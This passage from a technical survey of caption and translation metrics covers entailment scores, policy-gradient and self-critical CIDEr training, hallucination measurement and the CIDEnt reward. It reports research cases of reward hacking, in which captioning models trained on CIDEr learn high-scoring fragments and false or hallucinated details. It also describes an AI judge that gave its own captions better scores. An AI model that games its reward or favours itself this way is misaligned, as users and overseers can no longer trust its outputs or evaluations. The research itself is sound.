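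In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of comparison on translations, with many more types of error. They took 1,000 sentences in ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate and repaired the bad translations. Then they made altered copies, most with exactly one error. The copies cover 35 types of change, with about 1,000 examples each, and the researchers graded most types by severity. Repeating the last word is a minor error, translating "church" as "building" is a major one, and a negation, a wrong number or a wrong name is critical. Some critical errors add only one word, such as "power" before "plants" in a sentence about how plants look their best in a natural environment.

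Karpinska and colleagues used 14 metrics to score the correct version and the version with an error against a human translation. Metrics that use neural networks, such as BERTScore, did far better than those that compare strings, such as BLEU. According to Chen and Eger, the newer metrics mostly scored the correct version higher in over 95% of cases.

### A true paraphrase against a false near-copy

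A metric passes these tests if the error lowers the score at all. Chen and Eger built a harder test, in which word overlap favours the wrong answer. Each item has a reference, a true paraphrase of it and a false near-copy, and the metric should score the paraphrase higher:

$$m(\text{reference},\ \text{paraphrase}) > m(\text{reference},\ \text{near-copy})$$

The paraphrases come from pairs that people had labelled as equivalent, or from translating the reference into German and back. A program made the near-copies by altering the reference. Nine of the twelve types of alteration are *adequacy* errors, which change the content: an added noun, dropped words, a wrong noun, verb or adjective, a negation, and wrong numbers, pronouns or names. The other three are *fluency* errors: scrambled word order, a typing error, and a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

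In one item, the reference is "Who serves as president of the United States is critically important for Mexicans." In the paraphrase, anyone who serves as president "is crucial to Mexicans", while the negated copy inserts "not" before "critically". COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations, scores the paraphrase 1.067 and the negated copy 1.086. An entailment classifier scores the paraphrase 0.974 and the negated copy 0.044.

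The table shows how often each metric preferred the paraphrase, averaged over several sets of English sentences. The last column shows each metric's correlation with human ratings of individual translated sentences from the annual WMT translation contests.

| Metric | Correct, all errors | Correct, adequacy errors | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 |
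| ROUGE | 34.3% | 28.7% | 0.425 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| Entailment classifier (RoBERTa) | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| Entailment classifier (DeBERTa) | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

BLEU and ROUGE are well below the 50% expected from guessing. Excluding ties, always choosing the candidate with the *lower* BLEU score would have been right on about 73% of the adequacy errors. On a similar test with summaries, BLEU was right on 10.9% of the adequacy errors and ROUGE on 11.7%, while the two classifiers reached 90.5% and 84.3%. BLEURT, which, like COMET, was trained on human ratings, is the best of the other metrics in the table but still fails on a fifth of the adequacy errors. In one of its failures, the near-copy replaces the country Mali with "Melissa".

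Metrics looked better on DEMETR because Karpinska and colleagues compared a machine translation with an altered copy of that same translation. Apart from the planted error, both differ from the human reference in the same ways, so those differences cancel out. In the harder test, the penalty for the error has to exceed the penalty for rewording a true sentence.

Two further results support this explanation. When Chen and Eger put a wrong number and a negation into the same sentence, the metrics' accuracy rose by an average of 28 percentage points. Two errors remove more shared words than one, so the near-copy scores lower. Chen and Eger also compared two sets of paraphrases, one worded less like the references. Every metric did worse on that set, with losses ranging from 2 points for the entailment classifiers to 15 points.

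The figures for BLEU and ROUGE are close to a worst case, since Chen and Eger made the near-copies as similar to the reference as they could. Two captioning models will rarely produce exactly such a pair, but a similar one can arise when one model describes the scene correctly in unusual words and another uses the stock phrase with the wrong object. The test is easier for the classifiers in one respect, because the program picked its wrong nouns, verbs and adjectives at random. Chen and Eger expect more plausible substitutes to be harder to detect.

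### From three probabilities to one score

To turn a classifier's probabilities of entailment (*e*), neutral (*n*) and contradiction (*c*) into a single score, Chen and Eger tried five formulas:

$$e, \qquad -c, \qquad e-n, \qquad e-c, \qquad e-n-2c$$

The formulas differ in how they treat an unsupported detail and an outright falsehood. Take "a man is playing basketball" as the premise and suppose that a classifier gives three candidates the following probabilities (invented, but typical of a confident classifier):

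| Candidate | *e*, *n*, *c* | *e* | −*c* | *e* − *n* | *e* − *c* | *e* − *n* − 2*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the guy plays basketball | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| a man is playing basketball with his brother | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.85 | 0.00 | −0.95 |
| a man is playing football | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.90 | −0.06 | −0.88 | −1.86 |

Using *e* alone penalizes the unsupported brother almost as much as the wrong sport. Using −*c* barely penalizes the brother, so a model could add any details the reference didn't rule out. The formula *e* − *n* ranks the false caption well above the unsupported one because it subtracts only the neutral probability. The last two formulas rank all three candidates sensibly. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *e* − *n* − 2*c* equals 2*e* − *c* − 1, so it also rewards entailment and penalizes contradiction,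 with twice the weight on entailment.

Chen and Eger also varied which text served as the premise. In the first setup, the reference must entail the candidate, as in Pasunuru and Bansal's check. In the second, the candidate must entail the reference. The third averages the probabilities from both. A candidate that is vaguer than the reference passes only the first check, so its average falls in the middle of the scale.

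Five formulas and three directions give 15 possible metrics. For each of two classifiers, Chen and Eger noted which metric did best on each dataset. The best metric always used the first direction on the four datasets with planted errors, and the average of both directions on the five sets of human ratings. This is probably because most of the planted errors put something in the candidate that the reference doesn't support, which is what the first direction tests for. People who rate translations also mark them down for omissions, which only the second direction can detect.

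For translations, they chose *e*, averaged over both directions. For summaries with a human reference, *e* − *c* with the candidate as the premise worked best. Choosing a formula on the same data used for evaluation can inflate the results, so they repeated the evaluation with formulas chosen on the other datasets. Accuracy on planted errors in translations fell by only 0.7%.

One of the classifiers' two clear weaknesses is fluency errors, which they were mostly no better than guessing at detecting. A sentence with a typo or a verb in the wrong form still has the same meaning, so a classifier is likely to label it as entailed anyway. A caption metric therefore needs another way to detect bad grammar.

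The classifiers' scores also correlated less well with human ratings of single translations, at about 0.45 compared with 0.62 for BERTScore. Chen and Eger suspect this is because the training data has many simple sentences like "A girl is playing on a piano", while the test sentences came from news. Captions are much closer to the training sentences, so this mismatch should matter less for them, but Chen and Eger did not test captions. Another possible reason is that the classifiers' scores in their examples are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Such scores separate true from false, but they do little to rank a slightly wrong translation above a very wrong one.

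The two kinds of metric have complementary strengths, so Chen and Eger mixed them:

$$C = w N + (1 - w) M$$

Here *N* is the entailment score, *M* is an existing metric and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Both scores are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. With *w* between 0.2 and 0.3, the mixture's correlation with human ratings was on average 5–6% higher than the existing metric's, and its accuracy on planted errors was 14–16% higher (20–24% without the fluency errors). For BERTScore with *w* = 0.2, the gains were about 4% in correlation and 24% in accuracy. At the same weight, BLEURT's correlation fell slightly but its accuracy rose. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8.

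Giving the entailment score a small weight can change which sentence ranks higher, because entailment scores vary much more than BERTScore does. In one example, "she" replaced "he" in a sentence about George W. Bush. BERTScore gave this false sentence 0.982 and the true paraphrase 0.980, while the entailment classifier gave them 0.000 and 0.951. Before any rescaling, an entailment weight of 0.2 adds 0.19 to the paraphrase's score and nothing to the false sentence's. That is about a hundred times the 0.002 difference in BERTScore. Rescaling widens the BERTScore difference, but the entailment score still decides most close cases.

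When Chen and Eger combined BERTScore with other standard similarity metrics, correlation with human ratings improved little or not at all, and accuracy on planted errors often got worse.

### Training a metric on negation

Another remedy is to keep the metric and train it on the errors it misses. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, did this for BLEURT, which predicts a quality score from the reference and candidate together. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations or other contradictions and half paraphrases. Most of the false sentences came from existing collections, chiefly of Wikipedia claims and their refutations. A program made others by inserting or removing "not" at the verb. The target score was 0 for every contradictory pair and 1 for every paraphrase. To create NegBLEURT, they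 trained a very small version of BLEURT on these pairs and about 9,000 human-rated translations, which they added to preserve the model's performance on its original task.

They evaluated it with DEMETR's second measure, *sensitivity*, which reflects how far the score falls and not just whether it falls. They compared it with BLEURT-20, a well-established version of the metric.

| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
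|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Spelling mistake | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Last word repeated four times | 0.17 | 0.05 |

In the BLEURT-20 column, repeating the last word four times, a minor error, lowers the score slightly more than negating the sentence does. Such a metric can be more than 95% accurate at telling sentences from their own corrupted copies and still score a negated sentence higher than a clumsy but true one.

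Training made NegBLEURT penalize negation far more than any other single error, and it also improved the metric's detection of antonyms. But the metric now barely penalizes shuffled words and wrong genders, and it penalizes a spelling mistake three times as heavily as a wrong number. Anschütz and colleagues say that NegBLEURT detects other errors as well as before or better, which is true for some of them, such as wrong names, but not for these. Part of the difference may also come from the base model, which is much smaller than BLEURT-20.

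The gains depend on the training examples. When Anschütz and colleagues left out the Wikipedia claims, which made up most of the training data, sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35 and sensitivity to antonyms from 0.38 to 0.10. A metric trained this way learns to detect the kinds of error in its training data, so it would need examples of wrong objects and actions to detect those too.

### Errors in generated video captions

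Researchers who plant errors know the right answer, but models may make different errors. Liu and Wan hired three graduate students to check 6,552 sentences that captioning models had generated for 300 videos, some of everyday activities and some of cooking. The students marked a sentence as wrong if any part of it contradicted the video or described something not in it. They didn't count omissions. By majority vote, 57.0% of the sentences had at least one error, as did 87.8% of the paragraphs, but only 15.2% of the words were wrong.

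In captions for the videos of everyday activities, 38.3% of the errors concerned actions, 25.6% people and 19.6% objects. A test like FOIL, which swaps only object nouns, therefore represents only a minority of these errors. In captions for the cooking videos, 92.7% of the errors concerned objects, usually ingredients and utensils.

Liu and Wan then computed how well each metric correlated with the share of correct sentences in a paragraph. All the metrics in the table used human captions as references.

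| Metric | Everyday activities | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.173 | 0.237 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.151 | 0.333 |
| CIDEr | 0.141 | 0.123 |
| METEOR | 0.196 | 0.371 |
| BERTScore | 0.196 | 0.403 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.321 | 0.465 |
| FactVC | 0.438 | 0.558 |

CIDEr did best of the overlap metrics on the paragraphs with planted errors, but here it is last or nearly last. A paragraph with a planted error differs from the original only in that error, while two generated paragraphs differ in wording in many ways, most of which don't affect accuracy.

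The entailment classifier beats all the overlap metrics and BERTScore, but its lead disappears when the target is the students' five-point rating of the whole paragraph. On that target, it scored 0.238 for everyday activities and 0.420 for cooking, slightly below BERTScore's 0.243 and 0.426.

Liu and Wan's own metric, FactVC, measures the similarity between the vectors an image–text model assigns to the caption and to the reference. They trained it to prefer correct captions to corrupted ones, and trained the entailment classifier on the same corrupted captions. They based the corruptions on the types of error they had found in the generated captions. Both metrics therefore had an advantage over the others, so FactVC's lead over the classifier is fairer evidence than either metric's lead over BERTScore. Using the video as a reference alongside the text raises FactVC's correlations to 0.465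 and 0.583.

The evidence is mixed on how well CIDEr ranks whole models. On the cooking videos, CIDEr ranked the five models in the same order as their shares of correct sentences. On everyday activities, CIDEr ranked one model last, with a score of 19.3, although that model had the second-highest share of correct sentences, at 51.3%. Another model had a CIDEr score of 31.2 but only 44.3% correct sentences.

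Liu and Wan ran a smaller study on COCO images, with captions from five models for each of 200 pictures. The correlation between a metric's score and whether the caption had an error was 0.300 for CIDEr, 0.289 for ROUGE-L and 0.230 for BLEU-4. These correlations were stronger than on the everyday videos, but still far too weak for any of the metrics to detect errors reliably.

### Descriptions of edited images

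Metrics can also misrank models in the other direction, by placing the most error-prone model first. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe what had changed between a photograph and its edited version. People checked and completed a reference description for each of 783 edits. Yosef and colleagues split the descriptions into separate changes and computed a *hallucination rate*, the share of the changes a model reported that matched none in the human-checked reference.

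| Model | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Main change correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 27% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 31% | 67% |

GPT-4 scored highest on METEOR and ROUGE but also had the highest hallucination rate of the four models. Yosef and colleagues call it the least accurate model, which is consistent with its hallucination rate, although GPT-4 Turbo identified the main change slightly less often. GPT-4o, the best model, scored highest on BLEU, but only by 0.01.

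Length probably explains part of GPT-4's lead. It listed an average of 2.5 changes per edit, more than the other three models, while people listed six. A longer description has more chances to share words with a long reference, whether or not the changes it lists happened. Gemini 1.5 reported no change for 24% of the edits, so it had little text to match.

Descriptions of changes are hard for overlap metrics to score because they share so much stock phrasing and because the order of events matters. In one example in *EditInspector*, the reference describes an edit that removed a tree and added a flowerbed, and the candidate describes the reverse. The candidate still scores 0.73 on BLEU, 0.79 on ROUGE and 0.76 on METEOR.

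The accuracy measure could have favoured GPT-4o's descriptions, because GPT-4o was one of the models under test and also decided whether a model's change matched one on the human list. This bias is less likely to explain the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, where the overlap metrics and the hallucination rate also disagree.

### Long descriptions of video

Recent models write paragraphs instead of single sentences, so one wrong word lowers an overlap score even less. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, October 2026) tested overlap metrics on such text in a study called CaptionBench. Six current models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, each described 196 short clips. The typical description had 64 to 95 words, depending on the model. Annotators watched each clip and either accepted the description as written or rejected it and corrected the errors.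 They gave 1,144 verdicts, of which 752 were acceptances and 392 were rejections.

Khedia and colleagues scored each description against the other models' approved descriptions of the same clip, including the corrected ones. They report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted description scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A value of 0.5 means the score separates accepted from rejected descriptions no better than chance.

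| Score | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.510 | 0.473–0.546 |
| CIDEr-style | 0.528 | 0.488–0.567 |
| Length (shorter is better) | 0.524 | 0.486–0.562 |
| AI judge with access to the video | 0.558 | 0.519–0.597 |

BLEU-4 and the CIDEr-style score, which lacks CIDEr-D's clipping and length penalty, do no better than counting words. Using only the annotators' corrections as references didn't help, and BLEU-4 fell to 0.479. Comparing accepted and rejected descriptions of the same clip against identical references didn't help either, giving values between 0.500 and 0.526.

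The size of the corrections helps explain this. In 34.7% of the rejections, the annotator changed fewer than six words of the paragraph. Many rejected descriptions therefore kept nearly all their n-grams, while accepted ones lost matches wherever another model had used different words for the same scene.

The verdicts are not a perfect standard. Only one annotator judged each description. A reviewer then checked the work, but could see the first verdict and changed just 20 of 1,143. Without independent double annotation, nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Disagreement of this kind pulls every AUC towards 0.5. If a fraction α of the accepted descriptions deserved rejection and a fraction β of the rejected ones deserved acceptance, at random with respect to the score, then

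$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 20% of the verdicts in each group were wrong, a metric with a true AUC of 0.8 would still reach 0.68. Wrong verdicts could therefore hide a weak signal in BLEU but are unlikely to hide a strong one.

The authors also work for Deccan AI, an annotation company with a commercial interest in finding that automatic scores can't replace human correction. The references may also have put the overlap metrics at a disadvantage, since they are model outputs that people approved or repaired rather than captions that people wrote from scratch. But corrections kept a median of 93.5% of the draft's words, so the references were at least similar in style and length to the descriptions under test.

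Across the six models, BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.60 with the share of descriptions that annotators accepted, but with so few models this could easily be chance. BLEU-4 ranked Qwen3.8-27B third, although annotators accepted only 54.1% of its descriptions, the lowest share of the six. This was partly because a related model, Qwen3.8-Max, had supplied some of the references. With references from three unrelated models, Qwen3.8-27B dropped to fourth.

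The AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watched each clip and listed the defects in the description without seeing the annotator's verdict, with fewer defects giving a better score. It was the only one of the four to do better than chance, but a value of 0.558 is still weak. It was at some disadvantage because it also counted defects in a separate timeline that each model had written, while the verdicts covered only the main description. It also gave its own output better scores, listing an average of 1.19 defects in Gemini's captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the other models.

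## Training on CIDEr, and the entailment-corrected reward CIDEnt

When researchers use CIDEr only to compare finished captions, its blind spots distort only the comparison. In reinforcement learning, the CIDEr score becomes the *reward*, the number that training increases. The model generates many captions, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable, including any that are false.

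Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, set two criteria for a captioning metric: captions that people consider good should score high, and people should consider high-scoring captions good. A metric that meets only the first can still be useful for comparing models, but it makes a poor reward. SPICE is one such metric, because it takes little account of grammar or repetition. A model that Liu and colleagues trained on SPICE alone described a fire engine as "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and then added more streets and buses.

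### Policy-gradient training

Captioning models normally start with *cross-entropy* training, which raises the probability of each word in a human caption given the image and the human words before it:

$$L_{\text{XE}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(w^*_t \mid w^*_1,\dots,w^*_{t-1}\big)$$

*w*\*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the human caption and θ is the model's weights. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two drawbacks of training with cross-entropy. The first, which they called *exposure bias*, is that the model learns to predict each word from the preceding words of a human caption, but in use it must predict from the words it has already generated, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the caption. The second is that cross-entropy differs from the scores researchers later use to judge the captions.

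The usual training algorithm cannot increase BLEU or CIDEr directly. It needs to know how the score responds to a tiny change in the weights, and a tiny change usually leaves every word of the caption as it was. Ranzato and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* algorithm from 1992. For each image or clip, it works as follows:

1. The model generates a caption *c* by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities.
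2. A program scores the caption against the references, which gives the reward *r*(*c*).
3. The program subtracts a *baseline* *b*, an estimate of the reward that the model usually gets.
4. If the difference is positive, the algorithm changes the weights to make the caption more probable. If it is negative, the algorithm makes the caption less probable. The size of the change is proportional to the difference.

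The method works because only the probabilities in the expected reward depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, r(c) = \sum_c p_\theta(c)\, r(c)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c)$$

The right-hand side is an average over captions the model generates, so a single sampled caption gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. The algorithm does not need to differentiate the reward.

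CIDEr is never negative, so without a baseline every sampled caption would become more probable, and good captions would gain on bad ones only because they rose faster. Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as *b* does not depend on the sampled caption, because the probabilities of all captions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_c b\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(c) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

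A metric's blind spot matters here because the update can reinforce a wrong word. At each position, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score and converts these scores to probabilities. If it samples a word with probability *p*, the update raises that word's raw score in proportion to (*r* − *b*)(1 − *p*) and lowers each other word's raw score in proportion to (*r* − *b*) times that other word's probability. Suppose a model has generated "a panda is eating some" and gives "bamboo" a probability of 0.6 and "fried" 0.2. If it samples "fried" and the caption beats the baseline by 1, the raw score of "fried" rises by 0.8 units and that of "bamboo" falls by 0.6. The factor *r* − *b* is the same at every position, so when the correct words lift the caption's reward above the baseline, the wrong word's raw score rises too.

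Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating a separate value for each word. After each sampled word, the model completes the caption several times, and the average reward of the completions is that word's value. This gives a better estimate of what each word contributes to the score, but it cannot correct an error that the metric does not penalize.

Researchers train the model with cross-entropy before starting policy-gradient training, because a model with random weights would almost never generate a caption worth rewarding. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each position, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word captions.

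### Self-critical training

The best-known choice of baseline in captioning comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. They score a second caption, which the model generates by taking the most probable word at each step, as it would in normal use. This caption's score is the baseline:

$$b = r(\hat{c})$$

Training makes a sampled caption more probable only if it scores higher than *ĉ*, the caption the model would normally produce. This comparison removes the need for a second model to predict rewards. On the COCO evaluation server, the best CIDEr score rose from 104.9 to 114.7.

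Rennie and colleagues also trained the same simple model on four different metrics:

| Training | CIDEr | METEOR | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 52.3 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 25.5 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 97.7 | 24.5 | 31.6 | 55.4 |
| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 51.3 |

Each metric reached its highest value when it was used as the reward. Only training on CIDEr produced large gains on all four metrics, while training on METEOR lowered the other three. CIDEr was therefore the natural choice of reward, but all four metrics measure overlap with reference captions, so gains on all of them are weak evidence that the captions became more accurate.

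Training also raised CIDEr-D scores in a way the metric's designers had tried to prevent with clipping and a length penalty. Most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". Rennie and colleagues solved this by counting the end of the sentence as a word, so a caption that breaks off in the wrong place loses matches.

Luo (2020) reports in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* that self-critical training became the standard for captioning, and improves its results with no added overhead by changing the baseline. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still uses CIDEr as the reward, but its baseline is the average reward of several captions sampled for the same image. Recent work on long captions uses a related algorithm, GRPO, which needs no learned baseline because it compares each caption with others in a sampled group (*VCap*,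 2026). *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference model.

### The mixed loss

Another way to keep a model from drifting is to continue cross-entropy training alongside the reward. Ranzato and colleagues first applied cross-entropy to the whole caption, then used the reward for the last few words and gradually extended it to the earlier words. Liu and colleagues found this schedule unstable and had to run it ten times with different settings to get its best result.

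Pasunuru and Bansal also tried the schedule, but found that captions stayed more fluent with a *mixed loss*, a weighted sum of the two objectives over the whole caption:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{XE}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{RL}}$$

Here *L*_RL is the negative of the expected reward. γ is set between 0.9985 and 0.9995, which leaves cross-entropy a weight of at most 0.0015. At γ = 0.9995, a sampled caption that beats the baseline by 0.5 has about a thousand times the weight of the human caption. But updates from sampled captions partly cancel out, since some are positive and others negative, while cross-entropy always pulls towards the human captions.

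*Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (Phan, Henter and colleagues, 2017) showed that cross-entropy training uses the same update as CIDEr training, but with a human caption in place of the sampled one and a constant weight of 1. Weighting each human caption by its CIDEr score against the clip's other captions raised the model's CIDEr score by about 2 points without any sampling. Some of the gain from CIDEr training may therefore come from learning to write like a typical annotator.

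### CIDEr training and hallucinated objects

Training on metrics improves captions overall. Liu and colleagues asked people to rate captions for 492 COCO images as bad, okay, good or excellent. After cross-entropy training, 38% of captions were rated better than "bad", and every model then trained on metrics did significantly better, though still far below the 87% for human captions. The best reward was SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr. It beat a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE by 4 percentage points, although the mixture scored higher on all the COCO metrics.

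An overall rating can improve while a particular kind of error becomes more common. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured one such error with a metric they called CHAIR. It has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

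CHAIR uses a list of synonyms to find words that name any of 80 COCO object types. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in COCO's object annotations for the image nor in any of the human captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave objects out of their captions, and the annotations cover "dining table" but not the other kinds of table that people mention. CHAIR does not check actions, attributes or negations.

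In one example, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is hallucinated, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33. Its CIDEr score is 0.87, while another model's correct caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", gets 0.54.

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models after cross-entropy training and after self-critical training on CIDEr. The last two columns give CHAIRₛ.

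| Model | CIDEr, cross-entropy | CIDEr, self-critical | Hallucination, cross-entropy | Hallucination, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but hallucination also rose for the three best, by more than half for TopDown. With 5,000 test images, the small improvement for FC could be chance, but the increases for the two TopDown models are too large to be chance.

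The increase for Att2In depends on how the model generates captions. The table shows results for *beam search*, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. When Att2In kept only one, its hallucination rate after self-critical training was 10.8% instead of 12.2%. Beam search reduced hallucination in all the models trained with cross-entropy, so the self-critical version of Att2In was probably no worse than the original when both kept only one partial caption.

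Training one model to produce captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones had the opposite effect. The model's CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but its hallucination rate fell from 10.7% to 8.2%.

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalize hallucinated objects enough. An example with invented scores shows how this can encourage guessing. Suppose a caption that names a specific object scores 2.0 if the object is right and 1.0 if it is wrong, while a caption without the object scores 0.9. If the guess is right with probability *q*, its expected score is 1.0 + *q*, which is higher than 0.9 even when the guess is certain to be wrong. In the bench example, which is real, the caption with the wrong object scored higher, though the two captions also differ in other words.

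Single-caption scores also show that the penalty is weak. For the three models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, the correlation between a caption's score and the absence of hallucinated objects ranged from 0.185 to 0.258 for CIDEr and from 0.215 to 0.318 for SPICE. They also asked people to rate captions from five models for 500 images. CIDEr's correlation with these ratings was 0.282, and adding 1 − CHAIRₛ to the score raised the correlation to 0.321.

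Later work found the same problem in other models. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) reports that self-critical training raises both the usual scores and hallucination. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested larger models first trained on millions of image–text pairs. They used COCO and NoCaps, a collection whose images include many objects that COCO's captions don't cover. The table shows the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

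| Model | COCO, before CIDEr training | COCO, after | New objects, before | New objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | 13.0% | 13.5% | – | – |
| VinVL Base | 10.0% | 10.9% | 21.2% | 32.1% |
| VinVL Large | 10.5% | 10.6% | – | – |
| OFA Large | 8.9% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 12.4% |

On COCO, the changes are small and go in both directions, and most could be due to chance. On images with new objects, VinVL Base hallucinated in about 50% more captions after CIDEr training, yet its CIDEr score on those images rose from 83.1 to 87.5. Dai and colleagues think CIDEr training makes models more likely to add details that might be wrong. For instance, OFA described a dresser correctly before the training but added a nonexistent mirror afterwards. *CCCaption* (2026) still lists severe hallucinations and overly long descriptions among the problems reinforcement learning has caused in captioning.

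### The CIDEnt reward

Pasunuru and Bansal argued in *Multi-Task Video Captioning with Video and Entailment Generation* (2017) that a caption should follow from its video, because the caption describes some of the video's objects and events. They trained one network alternately on captioning clips and on writing sentences entailed by a premise, using the 190,113 entailed pairs in SNLI for the second task. This taught the network by example but did not penalize it for a false caption.

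Pasunuru and Bansal's second paper that year, on entailment rewards, adds such a penalty. While training a model on CIDEr, they noticed that some of its sampled captions were false but scored very high. For a clip with the reference "a panda is eating some bamboo", the model sampled "a panda is eating some fried". This caption's CIDEr score was 256.8, about three times the average on the higher-scoring of their two datasets. An entailment classifier gave it an entailment probability of only 0.14.

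The classifier comes from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). It aligns each word in one sentence with the most closely related words in the other, for example matching "awake" with "cannot sleep". It then compares each aligned pair and adds up the comparisons to predict a label. The basic version ignores word order. Pasunuru and Bansal used a version that also relates words within each sentence and partly accounts for the distance between them.

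They describe the classifier as 92% accurate on entailment in captions. This figure is the share of entailed pairs that it labels correctly, 92.1% on SNLI's development set, so the classifier seldom rejects a sound caption. How often it accepts a false caption depends on the other two labels, for which its accuracy was 83.7% (neutral) and 86.7% (contradiction). Parikh and colleagues note that many of the remaining errors occur because the classifier misses "one critical word". Given the premise "A woman closes her eyes as she plays her cello", it labelled "The woman has her eyes open" as entailed.

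The entailment score, *Ent*, is the highest probability that the classifier gives for any of the clip's references. The reward is then

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } \text{Ent} < \beta \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold β is 0.33. Pasunuru and Bansal set the penalty λ close to the model's average CIDEr score before reinforcement learning. They used 0.45 for MSR-VTT (10,000 clips) and 0.75 for YouTube2Text (1,970 clips), or 45 and 75 points when CIDEr is multiplied by 100.

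Taking the maximum is reasonable because annotators describe different parts of a clip, and a true caption only needs to follow from one description. But it gives a false caption more chances to pass. If the classifier had an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting a false caption against each reference, the caption would pass 33% of the time with MSR-VTT's 20 references and 55% with YouTube2Text's 40. The effect should be smaller in practice because the references resemble one another.

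The threshold is also lenient, because it misses some captions for which neutral or contradiction is the most likely label. Pasunuru and Bansal correctly explain that a score below 0.33 means the classifier has chosen one of these labels, since one of them must then have a higher probability than entailment. But a caption with probabilities of 0.35 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, for example, escapes the penalty.

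### Results

Pasunuru and Bansal compared three versions of their model, each an average of five training runs. One was trained with cross-entropy alone, and the other two were trained further with the mixed loss, one with CIDEr as the reward and the other with CIDEnt.

The last column of the table is calculated from their figures. Every caption that fails the check loses the same amount, λ, so the share of captions that failed is the difference between average CIDEr and average CIDEnt, divided by λ. For the first row, this is (44.6 − 34.4)/45 = 23%. The calculation assumes that they used the same λ for evaluation as for training.

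| Dataset and training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr-D | CIDEnt | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT, cross-entropy | 38.6 | 27.7 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 34.4 | 23% |
| MSR-VTT, CIDEr | 39.1 | 28.2 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 30% |
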